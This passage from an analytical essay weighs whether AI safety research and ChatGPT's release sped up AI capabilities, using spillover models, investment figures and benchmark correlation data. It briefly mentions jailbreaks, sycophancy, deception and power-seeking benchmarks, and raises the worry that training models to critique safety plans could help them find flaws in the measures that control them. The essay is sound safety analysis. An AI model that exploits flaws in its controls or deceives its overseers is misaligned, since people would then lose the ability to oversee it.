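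*C* is above 1 because a lost month leaves less time for everything that reduces the risk from AI, including new laws and public understanding as well as safety research. A value of 10 means that safety research makes up about a tenth of that activity. The ratio rule counted only the lost safety research, which is equivalent to setting *C* at 1, so Christiano's model gives lost time ten times as much weight. He thinks *C* was much lower in the past, when hardly anyone was preparing, and expects it to rise as more of society responds to AI. On this view, a week lost in 2018 did less harm than a week lost in 2026.

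He thinks the result is probably too high because the model treats capabilities research as the only thing that shortens timelines. He puts its share at under 30%, with better chips, experience with products and the training of new staff making up much of the rest. Correcting for this lowers the range to 0.3–3%, and his own estimate is about 1%. But if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics to avoid spillover, he thinks they would lose much more than 30% of their output, because they would crowd into the topics that remained.

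Christiano's critics mostly disagree with him about *B*. He says people in the safety community seem to put it at around 1, and at around 10 for the best alignment work. A value of 10 means that a good alignment researcher speeds up capabilities ten times as much as they would by working on capabilities directly, which could be true if people also learn how to build a mind by understanding how to align one. The table keeps *C* at 10 and omits the correction for chips and other inputs.

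| Effect on capabilities, compared with direct work (*B*) | Safety is 1% of researchers | Safety is 10% of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| The same | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times as much | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, spillover cancels the whole benefit of safety research. With the correction, only the bottom right-hand case, at 300%, still does net harm. Christiano suspects that many people who call a project harmful really think it does nothing for safety. Such a project would be a waste of effort even without spillover, so they would do better to argue directly about whether it helps safety.

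His estimate of his own influence suggests that an average value of *B* can be misleading. With *A* at 1% and *B* at 10%, all safety researchers together account for 0.1% of capabilities progress, which is less than the few tenths of a percent he attributes to himself. The difference is easier to explain if much of his effect came from training language models, which was closer to direct capabilities work. But it also suggests that a few projects cause most of the spillover. If so, most safety researchers can ignore the spillover from their own work, while a team at a leading company that is about to make a product much more useful should estimate its own *B*.

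Such a team may not be the best judge. Miotti and his co-author argue that because capabilities work brings money and prestige, people will find reasons to think it helps safety, and that only overwhelming evidence should justify doing it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the social pressure he had felt, at DeepMind and at his previous research centre, was to work on safety and avoid capabilities. *What just happened?* supports Miotti's view of the companies. It argues that their staff used extremely motivated reasoning about what would have happened without their alignment work, and that the line between alignment and capabilities research gradually eroded.

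### Does a small push compound?

Christiano's model treats a month of acceleration as a month lost. Miotti and his co-author argue that early pushes compound. If progress is exponential, this does not change the month-for-month loss, because a push brings every threshold closer by the same amount of time.

If capability doubles at regular intervals and a project raises it at once by a fraction *j*, every threshold arrives earlier by

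time gained = log₂(1 + *j*) × doubling time.

If capability doubles every year, a 5% increase saves about 26 days, the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

The essay has a graph in which a supposedly slight early boost to capabilities brings lethal AI years closer. The graph looks alarming because the boost is large. Shah calculated that it equals the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time.

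Miotti replied that the graph was only an illustration, and gave a financial example. If a discovery attracts another $2 billion of investment now and the money grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion after ten years (about $12 billion). But if the industry started with $100 billion and grew at the same rate, the extra money would still make it only 2% larger, and it would reach any given size about 40 days sooner.

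One commenter accepted this for exponential growth but wondered whether it would also hold for even faster growth. It would, as long as the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. In that case, a project that advances the field saves the time the field would have taken to make the same progress without it, however fast capabilities grow afterwards.

The objection does hold if a project permanently raises the rate of growth. If progress becomes 1% faster for good, a threshold ten years away arrives 36 days sooner, and one two years away arrives seven days sooner, so the earlier the speedup starts, the more time is lost. Miotti mentions that impressive results could cause such a speedup by attracting attention and investment. Research that only makes models slightly better is less likely to have this effect than research that makes them impressive to the public.

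Some of the time can also be regained later, as Christiano argued about overhang. AI Impacts looked for this effect in unpublished data on AI and other technologies. A researcher there reported that large advances seemed neither to slow nor to speed up the percentage rate of progress afterwards. The dataset was small and the analysis rough, but the result is weak evidence against both Christiano and Miotti.

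### Measuring safety and capabilities together

Researchers can test directly whether a safety method also improves general capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to report a new method's effects on both safety and general capabilities. Suppose two methods raise a model's safety score equally, but one also makes the model more intelligent. The benefit of that method is less clear, because greater intelligence can help or harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, preferably without affecting general capabilities.

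Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a model must detect inputs unlike anything it was trained to handle. They plotted models' anomaly detection scores against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in pictures. More accurate models were generally better at spotting anomalies, so anyone who improved accuracy would also appear to make progress on safety, even though the model would be no safer than expected from its accuracy. Other methods raised the anomaly detection score without much change in accuracy, and they count these as real safety gains. Such methods are also necessary, because if the trend continued, even a model with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% on anomaly detection.

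They see RLHF as an example of the problem because people prefer more intelligent models, so training on their preferences can make a model more capable in general. They suggest teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about particular tasks. They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers, saying that plenty of neglected problems can be studied now and that other people will advance capabilities anyway.

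Their test detects methods that make a model more intelligent, but it can miss methods that only make it easier to sell. For example, a technique that stopped a chatbot from insulting customers without changing any capability score would pass, even if it attracted billions of dollars in investment. One defender of the approach accepted that improving safety can make risks arrive sooner by making AI more commercially attractive, but considered this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. If Habryka's account of ChatGPT is right, the effect can be large.

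### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied a similar test to AI safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between the models, which was 71%, and used it as each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

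A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing natural images that mislead vision models | 0.98 |
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
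| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | −0.31 |
| Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text-based games | −0.50 |
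| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

(The first row covers vision models and uses ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. The row on confidence uses accuracy on a general-knowledge test.)

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. A company can therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They also found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would track capability. For example, scores on a test of whether a model can recognize moral considerations rose with capability, while scores on a test of how it behaves in games fell.

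Two measures of the same property can correlate very differently with accuracy. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the measure in the table. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, and another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24, and a lower score is better.

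The results in the middle of the table are less certain than those at either end. With 26 models, a correlation must reach about 0.39 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the jailbreak result is consistent with no relationship. Many of the models also belong to the same few families, so there are fewer than 26 independent cases.

These correlations show that gains in capability raise many safety scores. A comparison of finished models can't measure how much safety research speeds up capabilities, because researchers might improve a score that usually tracks capability with a method that does nothing for capability. The results are more useful for choosing what to work on. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies will solve much of it without the safety field, so safety researchers add less by working on it. Sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increased with capability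 in these models, so safety work on them is more likely to make a difference.

Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but their data don't establish this. As they recognize, theorists worry about failures that today's preference tests may not detect at all. Results from a poor test of alignment are not evidence that alignment improves automatically with capability.

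Some later work measures effects on both safety and capabilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, including on a benchmark that those systems had not seen. According to Anthropic, the team also used a fixed set of capability tests to check that each method did not make the model worse. That check protects the product's usefulness, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would also want to know whether any method had made the model more capable.

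### Training AI to do alignment research

As AI takes over more research, some people want to make it better at the kinds of thinking that alignment needs. Much of that thinking is what *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* calls conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that have no answer to check against and no agreed method for reaching one. Philosophy is the standard example, and many questions in AI safety are similar. The dataset comes from a group that includes Caspar Oesterheld, who works on conceptual reasoning at Redwood Research. In 2026, Anthropic published three benchmarks for the same skill, covering topics such as decision theory and the risks of advanced AI.

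A critic argued in 2026 that this is a bad bet, because the same weaknesses hold AI back in both alignment and capabilities research. Current systems are bad at messy conceptual problems and unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and fixing those weaknesses would help with both kinds of research. Training techniques also spread. Chain-of-thought prompting looked harmless, but it led to today's reasoning models. Faster AI progress would leave less time for work that better AI can't speed up much, such as persuading legislators to support a pause.

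The critic also doubted that skill is what alignment research lacks most. People have to trust AI before they can hand the work over to it, and companies still can't reliably stop their models from flattering users. The critic would therefore work on alignment directly.

Oesterheld replied that the overlap is small. One of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, who wanted AI to hold ethical debates in it could make models much better at debating in Ainu without making them better at ethical debate in general. Capabilities researchers often tell him that his proposed philosophy datasets are too far from companies' uses of AI to help much. He has also seen models reason absurdly about decision theory, for example by choosing an action "because 0>1", although he doesn't remember them making such mistakes in other mathematics. A little training might get them to use an ability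 they already have.

He agrees that new training techniques tend to spread, so he thinks outsiders should mostly work on other things, such as recording philosophers' discussions as training data or writing better instructions for the AI systems that grade answers. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Philosophy lacks such a check and depends on weaker methods, so improving those methods should help philosophy more than AI research. As for trust, he thinks current models are aligned well enough that making them more capable already makes them more helpful. He says, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5 is much better at experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1.

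His other argument is that an alignment project's benefits and drawbacks should be compared with those of the alternatives. Nearly every such project has some side effect on capabilities, so having one is not enough reason to reject it. Companies already spend so much on automating AI research that a small outside group can hardly speed it up, while conceptual reasoning gets less attention.

How much overlap is acceptable depends on Christiano's factor *C*. If *C* is 10, a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good, so a dataset that speeds up safety research by 5% breaks even if it speeds up capabilities research by 0.5%. If *C* is 1, it breaks even at 5%. Neither Oesterheld nor his critic has measured the overlap. Someone could do so by training two copies of a model, one with the conceptual reasoning data and one without, and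 comparing how much each improves at alignment questions and at AI research tasks.

Oesterheld is more worried about skills that would help an AI system take over but that companies are not trying to develop. For example, training a model to criticize safety plans could make it much better at finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Because nobody else is working on such a skill, the safety researchers who taught it would be responsible for most of the improvement.

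## What do the frameworks say about ChatGPT's release?

Judging ChatGPT's release requires estimating how much sooner AI will reach the capability threshold because of it, and how much safety work it added. The best-known attempt at the first estimate is an early 2023 exchange between Habryka and Christiano in the comments on Christiano's defence of RLHF.

### What Habryka and Christiano estimated

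Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had helped capabilities research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He increased his estimate of its impact by half when analysts at the bank UBS reported that ChatGPT had gained users faster than any earlier consumer application.

Christiano thought $10 billion was far too much. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that amount, since investors were also paying for GPT-4 and for products such as the image generator DALL-E. Many other things had also influenced AI investment, including Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI and Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively. Crediting each of them with an effect this large would give a total many times the actual variation in investment.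 He also expected that investors would have noticed language models soon anyway, so he preferred to ask how many dollars of investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

Habryka replied by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. His $10 billion figure was 8–20% of that amount, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

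Christiano had not realized that Habryka defined AI investment so broadly. If $10 billion meant an increase of 2–5%, he was probably happy to agree. He also withdrew part of his objection about credits, because the total effect of independent influences is the square root of the sum of their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each account for $10 billion, since √(100 × 10²) = 100.

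He guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought the release brought AGI one to four weeks closer. These figures assume diminishing returns to investment. If progress rose in proportion to investment, an extra 2–5% for one year would bring AGI 1 to 2.5 weeks closer.

Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the money that ChatGPT attracted to go directly towards AGI, and guessed that each dollar of it would shorten timelines 3 to 5 times as much as a dollar of other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by this factor gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka added more because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and because he expected the first wave of investment to attract further waves.

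Another commenter thought Habryka's total for 2023 was too high. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, but each had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. He guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups would make ChatGPT's $10 billion about 7% of the total, which moves Christiano's estimate somewhat closer to Habryka's.

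### Would GPT-4 have had the same effect?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have impressed the public anyway, ChatGPT's release brought the boom forward by at most 15 weeks. Habryka's upper figure is slightly above this limit.

ChatGPT's release could have affected the timing of AGI much less than it affected the boom. One commenter compared two accounts of how investors behave. In the first, money and talent start to flow when the public is first impressed, and only time limits how fast they arrive, so an earlier start brings everything forward. In the second, investment depends on how capable the visible systems are and how much they earn, so ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4 comes out on schedule. The commenter thought the truth was somewhere in between, and added that the leading companies already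 had enough money to work at close to full speed during those months.

His opponent argued that such effects compound, so a product released three months early brings AGI at least three months closer. But if another product would have attracted the same investors three months later, the early release brings AGI at most three months closer, unless it permanently raised the rate of progress. To shorten a ten-year timeline by a year, the release would have to make AI progress 11% faster from then on.

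The 15-week limit assumes that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 to the public as a chatbot without first seeing one succeed. If it would not have, the limit is the time until a rival launched one. One commenter thought Google and others were probably only about six months from launching their own.

Another commenter guessed that if OpenAI had not bet on scaling up GPT-2 and on RLHF, somebody would have developed something like ChatGPT three to seven years later than OpenAI did. But OpenAI had already made those bets by November 2022, and withholding a chatbot would not have undone them, so this estimate is relevant to judging OpenAI as a whole rather than the release of ChatGPT.

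*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* changes even more of the past. It imagines a world where nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction and people learn about language models in a "productivity spring" of 2025. Its author argues that DeepMind and OpenAI accelerated AI but also gave the leading companies an initial focus on safety. The imagined world gains a delay of more than two years, but its companies have never thought about the danger, so this may be a bad trade.

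### What investors did next

Later records allow a partial check on the 2023 guesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that global corporate investment in AI fell from $253 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023, recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and more than doubled to $582 billion in 2025. These totals include acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings as well as private funding. Private funding alone was $113 billion in 2022, $104 billion in 2023, $151 billion in 2024 and $345 billion in 2025, so Habryka's guess of about $100 billion for start-ups in 2023 was close.

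Investment might have fallen further in 2023 without ChatGPT, so the fall does not show that ChatGPT had no effect. But it makes an effect much larger than $10 billion in that year unlikely, unless the rest of AI investment was collapsing.

Deals also leave out what large companies spend on their own equipment, which rose steadily. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, the quarterly capital spending of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, grew by almost 180% in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, to $142 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses a different list of companies and finds growth of 70% a year, to nearly $500 billion in 2025. Hyperscalers plan to spend about $700 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will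 spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). The credit research firm CreditSights, cited by Silicon Canals, estimates that about 75% of the companies' capital spending in 2026 will pay for AI infrastructure.

McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that American data centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. A general investment boom therefore does not explain the rise. ChatGPT is an obvious possible explanation for why investors came to prefer AI to other investments, but so are better models and growing revenue.

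These sums are far larger than $10 billion, but they don't refute Christiano. Suppose the release only brought the whole spending curve forward by four weeks. With spending of $500 billion in 2025 and growth of 70% a year, that shift would account for about $20 billion in 2025 alone. A six-month shift would account for about $117 billion. When spending grows this fast, even a very short shift moves a lot of money, so the size of the boom is weak evidence of how many weeks were lost because of the release.

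Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the companies developing the most advanced models, even though capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. This supports Habryka's view that an average AI dollar does little to bring AGI closer. It also suggests that much of the money spent since ChatGPT's release was of this kind, so Habryka's multiplier applies to only part of that spending. A range of 1 to 16 weeks still looks reasonable for the effect of the release itself, and a year is possible only if competition permanently raised the pace.

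### How much safety growth can the release take credit for?

The release explains only part of the safety field's growth since 2022, because the field was already growing and some of the increase comes from better counting. A more careful estimate uses the organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Only non-technical organisations formed faster after ChatGPT, with 18 founded in two years instead of 6. Suppose the release caused the extra 12, or two thirds of the new organisations. Non-technical organisations founded after 2022 employ about 195 people, and two thirds of that is 130. Without those 130, the field would have had about 963 people instead of 1,093, so the release would have made it about 13.5% larger.

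By this estimate, the release added no technical researchers, which is too low because existing organisations also hired people and newcomers joined from universities. The estimated effect is much larger when measured by conference papers. If the trend from 2019 to 2022 had continued, the main machine-learning conferences would have accepted about 340 safety papers in 2025. They accepted 744, or 117% more, though some of those papers were due more to new language models than to ChatGPT.

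Training programmes may also have contributed to the growth in safety capacity. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 68% of alumni of the MATS fellowship had published alignment research during or since the programme, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Only 24% said that MATS had sped up their publication by a month or more. MATS was already training people in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

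The two claims can overlap. Someone who began to worry about AI after using ChatGPT, and then learned to do research at MATS, might have published nothing if either had been missing. Each can then be given full counterfactual credit for the same paper, so these credits can add up to more than 100%. This means that a critic of ChatGPT can't simply subtract MATS's share from the growth, and a defender can't add the two shares together.

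The argument about GPT-4 also applies to safety, because GPT-4 would presumably have worried many of the same researchers and politicians. If ChatGPT's release brought forward both the growth of the safety field and the threshold by 15 weeks, the only loss is 15 weeks of work by the field at its 2022 size. In that time, 400 people would have done about 115 researcher-years of work, which the 2025 field does in five and a half weeks.

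If the release brought the threshold forward by only four weeks but the safety field's growth forward by 15, it helped. The larger field gets 11 more weeks before the threshold, which adds about 230 researcher-years at its 2025 size, more than the 115 it lost at the start. This could happen if companies were already working at nearly full speed while everyone else was waiting for a reason to pay attention.

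### Applying the break-even formula

The break-even formula, *d*/(*T* − *d*), gives the increase in safety work needed to make up for losing *d* years out of *T*. With ten years left, making up for four lost weeks takes 0.8% more safety work, 16 weeks takes 3.2%, one year takes 11%, and five years takes 100%. A 13.5% increase is enough to make up for any one of these losses except the five years.

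With three years left, the figures are 2.6% for four weeks, 11% for 16 weeks and 50% for a year. These three years can't be counted from ChatGPT's release, because that period ended in November 2025. The three-year case instead fits someone who expects the threshold around the end of 2029 and thinks that the people ChatGPT brought into safety have only recently begun to contribute much. Those people then have three years to make up for whatever time was lost because of the release.

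Dilution and spillover raise the bar. Suppose that newcomers are half as productive as experienced researchers, that returns diminish with a power of 0.5, and that spillover cancels 10% of the value of the extra work. If *x* is the increase in safety work from the basic formula, the required increase in headcount is

((1 + *x*/0.9)² − 1) / 0.5.

The field would have to grow by 3.5% to make up for losing four weeks out of ten years, and by 14% to make up for losing 16 weeks, Habryka's upper estimate. Growth of 13.5% falls just short of the latter. If only three years are left, making up for four weeks requires 12% growth, which 13.5% just covers. Dilution accounts for most of the required growth, since removing spillover lowers the 14% only to 13%.

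### Serial work and access to models

On Soares's view, losing even four weeks may do only harm, because adding people can't shorten the theoretical work. ChatGPT's release also did not obviously start any neglected theoretical work, since the number of people working on agent foundations fell after 2022.

This conclusion is weaker when we don't know how long the serial work will take. Suppose again that the longest serial part is equally likely to take anything from 0 to 50 years. With ten years left, the field has a 20% chance of finishing it, and losing a year reduces that to 18%. If the field also has a 50% chance of finishing the parallelizable work, newcomers would have to raise that chance to 55.6% to make up for a lost year, but only to 50.4% to make up for four lost weeks.

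Under the access view, whether the release was justified depends on when the lost time would have occurred. For example, over a ten-year period, a year of research might be worth 0.1 units for the first seven years, when models are weak, and 1 unit for the last three. If the release removed one of the first seven years, the field would need 2.8% more safety work to compensate, compared with 37% more if it removed one of the last three.

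If ChatGPT's release only made investors notice language models earlier, it mostly shortened the period when models were weak. But if it permanently raised their spending, the effect comes later, because data centres take years to build. The spending record fits a late effect, since the largest increases came in 2025 and 2026, when models had become much more useful to study. Growth at a constant percentage would also put the largest increases in the latest years, though, so we can't tell from the record whether spending is higher than it would have been without the release.

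Some defenders also credit OpenAI with giving researchers better systems to study. One commenter argued that language models had overturned so many assumptions about AI that most earlier alignment research would have been a dead end. On this view, the time that matters begins when researchers can make real technical progress, and OpenAI brought that date forward along with the date of AGI. Another commenter thought language models always arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. If so, getting language models earlier also brings AGI forward, and researchers don't gain any time between the two.

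The effect of building language models early also depends on what limits progress towards AGI. If the falling price of computing power alone determines when AGI arrives, building the models early gives researchers more time with them without bringing AGI closer. If progress depends on new ideas, every early success shortens the time left before AGI. The commenter who drew this contrast thought reality was closer to the second case, and therefore judged OpenAI harshly. All of these arguments concern the development of the models much more than ChatGPT's release, because researchers could already use similar models.

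The table shows how much the release had to enlarge the safety field, and whether a 13.5% increase is enough. "Adjusted" rows include dilution and spillover, and the access rows use the invented values above.

| Framework | 4 weeks lost | 16 weeks lost | 1 year lost | 5 years lost | Assumption that changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule, ten years left | 0.8%, enough | 3.2%, enough | 11%, enough | 100%, too little | If the field was going to grow by 20% a year anyway, one lost year takes 25%, and 13.5% is too little |
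| Ratio rule, three years left | 2.6%, enough | 11%, enough | 50%, too little | Impossible | If papers measure the growth better than staff, the increase is 117%, enough for a lost year |
| Adjusted, ten years left | 3.5%, enough | 14%, just too little | 52%, too little | 691%, too little | If newcomers are as productive as veterans, 16 weeks takes only 7% |
| Adjusted, three years left | 12%, just enough | 54%, too little | 284%, too little | Impossible | If returns diminish with a power of 0.2, even four weeks takes 31% |
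| Serial work is the only bottleneck | No increase is enough | No increase is enough | No increase is enough | No increase is enough | If the parallelizable work might also be late, extra people can compensate |
| Access view, early time lost | 0.2%, enough | 0.8%, enough | 2.8%, enough | 16%, just too little | If the extra investment speeds up the final years, the next row applies |
| Access view, late time lost | 2.1%, enough | 9%, enough | 37%, too little | 640%, too little | If using up an overhang makes the final years longer, less time is lost |

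If the release shortened the time available for safety research by one to four weeks, which is Christiano's figure, every row except the serial one favours the release, but if it shortened that time by a year, most rows go against it. The disagreement about how much time was lost therefore matters more than most of the disagreements about how safety research works.

All the favourable results depend on the 13.5%, and on counting people in policy and governance as safety capacity. If only technical research counts, the release added almost no safety capacity by the method based on new organisations, and any loss of time would outweigh the gain. If GPT-4 would soon have attracted the same people, most of the 13.5% and most of the lost time can't be attributed to the release.

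### Public awareness

The table counts only lost safety research. By Christiano's factor *C* of 10, that is about a tenth of the harm from lost time, so losing four weeks does as much harm as losing 40 weeks of safety research. With ten years left, this raises the break-even increase from 0.8% to about 8%. But the other nine tenths of the harm includes lost progress on laws and public understanding, which the release may have advanced far more than it advanced research.

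The researcher Andrew Critch argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that OpenAI had reduced existential risk on balance, mainly because its products were "helpful-yet-fallible" enough for society to discuss AI in concrete terms. Using a chatbot that confidently makes things up gives people direct experience of AI's failures, which an essay on superintelligence does not.

Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and at under 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. If regulation is that important, a few weeks of research are worth giving up for a public that might demand it. But he also wanted the government to ban Microsoft from training large models, because he considered its deployment of AI reckless. Microsoft's recent behaviour had led him to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction from a single out-of-control AI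 from 10–15% to 15–25%. One reader objected that Microsoft could act this way only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner. Critch's favourable view of OpenAI leaves out much of the added risk from that partnership.

Another reader replied that safety researchers didn't need ChatGPT because they were already doing good work with text-davinci-002, a comparable OpenAI model that was publicly available but hard for ordinary people to use. He thought ChatGPT changed their research only a little, while the money it attracted went mostly into general capabilities.

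This is a good answer to the access view, but only a partial answer to Critch, whose argument was about society. The same reader agreed that the public would not have become as aware of AI without a product it could try, but he denied that the awareness was worth the investment that came with it. Someone asked whether the world could have had the awareness without the investment, since the hype was a large part of what frightened people. If it couldn't, the choice is between having both early and having both late, and early is better for anyone who thinks governments need more time than companies.

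Another objection is that the public would have become frightened at about the same level of capability anyway, whereas OpenAI's decisions did cause the race between companies. The reader who passed on this argument found it plausible, but he thought people were alarmed because ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 appeared within a few months. If the same products had come out slowly, the public might have got used to each one before the next appeared.

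The alarm also depended on people who were ready to explain the risk. One commenter imagined a world in which ChatGPT convinces politicians that AI is helpful, safe and easy to control, and respected academics are unwilling to call it an extinction risk. In that world, the release could have led to the same investment with little of the concern. On this view, the safety field deserves part of the credit for the public's reaction, and a similar product released before the field existed might have done much more harm.

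### Policy

Politicians reacted within months of ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) reports that US senator Chris Murphy discussed it on Twitter and concluded, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." AI researchers and ethicists criticized him for misunderstanding the technology and indulging in futuristic hype. He complained that one critic's comments would stop people like him from joining the conversation.

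In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It attracted wide media coverage and over 30,000 signatures, but many people who work on AI policy strongly criticized it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the dispute as a sign of a growing identity-based conflict between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about more powerful systems later. Attention to AI grew faster than agreement about how to use that attention, so the value of politicians becoming interested a few months early depends on whether they used the extra time.

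The letter also shows how hard it is to attribute a political effect to ChatGPT. It came out in the same month as GPT-4 and used GPT-4 as its limit. Much the same letter might have appeared even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, though it would probably have reached fewer people.

An early start may still help most with policy. The commenter who compared the two accounts of investment thought regulation is slow to follow public attention and limited mainly by calendar time, more so than AI research is. If so, 15 weeks of earlier attention might bring laws forward by nearly 15 weeks and AGI by much less. This argument should carry no weight for people who expect little from governments.

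### Competition between laboratories

Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the lost weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI laboratories, and expected regulation to be much harder if both companies committed to AI.

A reply suggested the opposite, because large companies often support rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. When Habryka asked where this had happened, the commenter gave examples from ChatGPT, such as taxi companies lobbying against ride-sharing and telecoms companies lobbying against net neutrality. These examples are weak support because the taxi companies wanted to restrict a rival technology, not to slow their own, and the telecoms companies were opposing a rule.

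Spending since then suggests that competition has become a strong force. Silicon Canals quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If each company reasons this way, each spends more because the others do, even before customers have shown they will pay for the result. Investors have not always approved. When the companies reported their spending plans in April 2026, shares in Meta and Microsoft fell, according to Fortune, while those of Alphabet and Amazon rose on strong cloud growth.

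One critic guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months over about nine months, because OpenAI would otherwise have felt less pressure to add features to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The estimate is probably too high, since it treats new product features as progress towards AGI. But it shows how competition could shorten timelines far more than the release itself did. If the rivalry that followed ChatGPT permanently made AI progress 5% faster, a threshold ten years away would arrive about 25 weeks sooner, which is more than Habryka's upper estimate.

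Competition also affects whether anyone can act on the warning. A company that learns something alarming about its models can pause more easily if it has two rivals than if it has ten, and an international agreement is harder to reach when more companies have large sums at stake. Headcounts don't measure these effects. If ChatGPT's release made a later slowdown much less likely, the harm could exceed everything in the table, but the benefit could be just as large if the public concern the release created made a slowdown politically possible.
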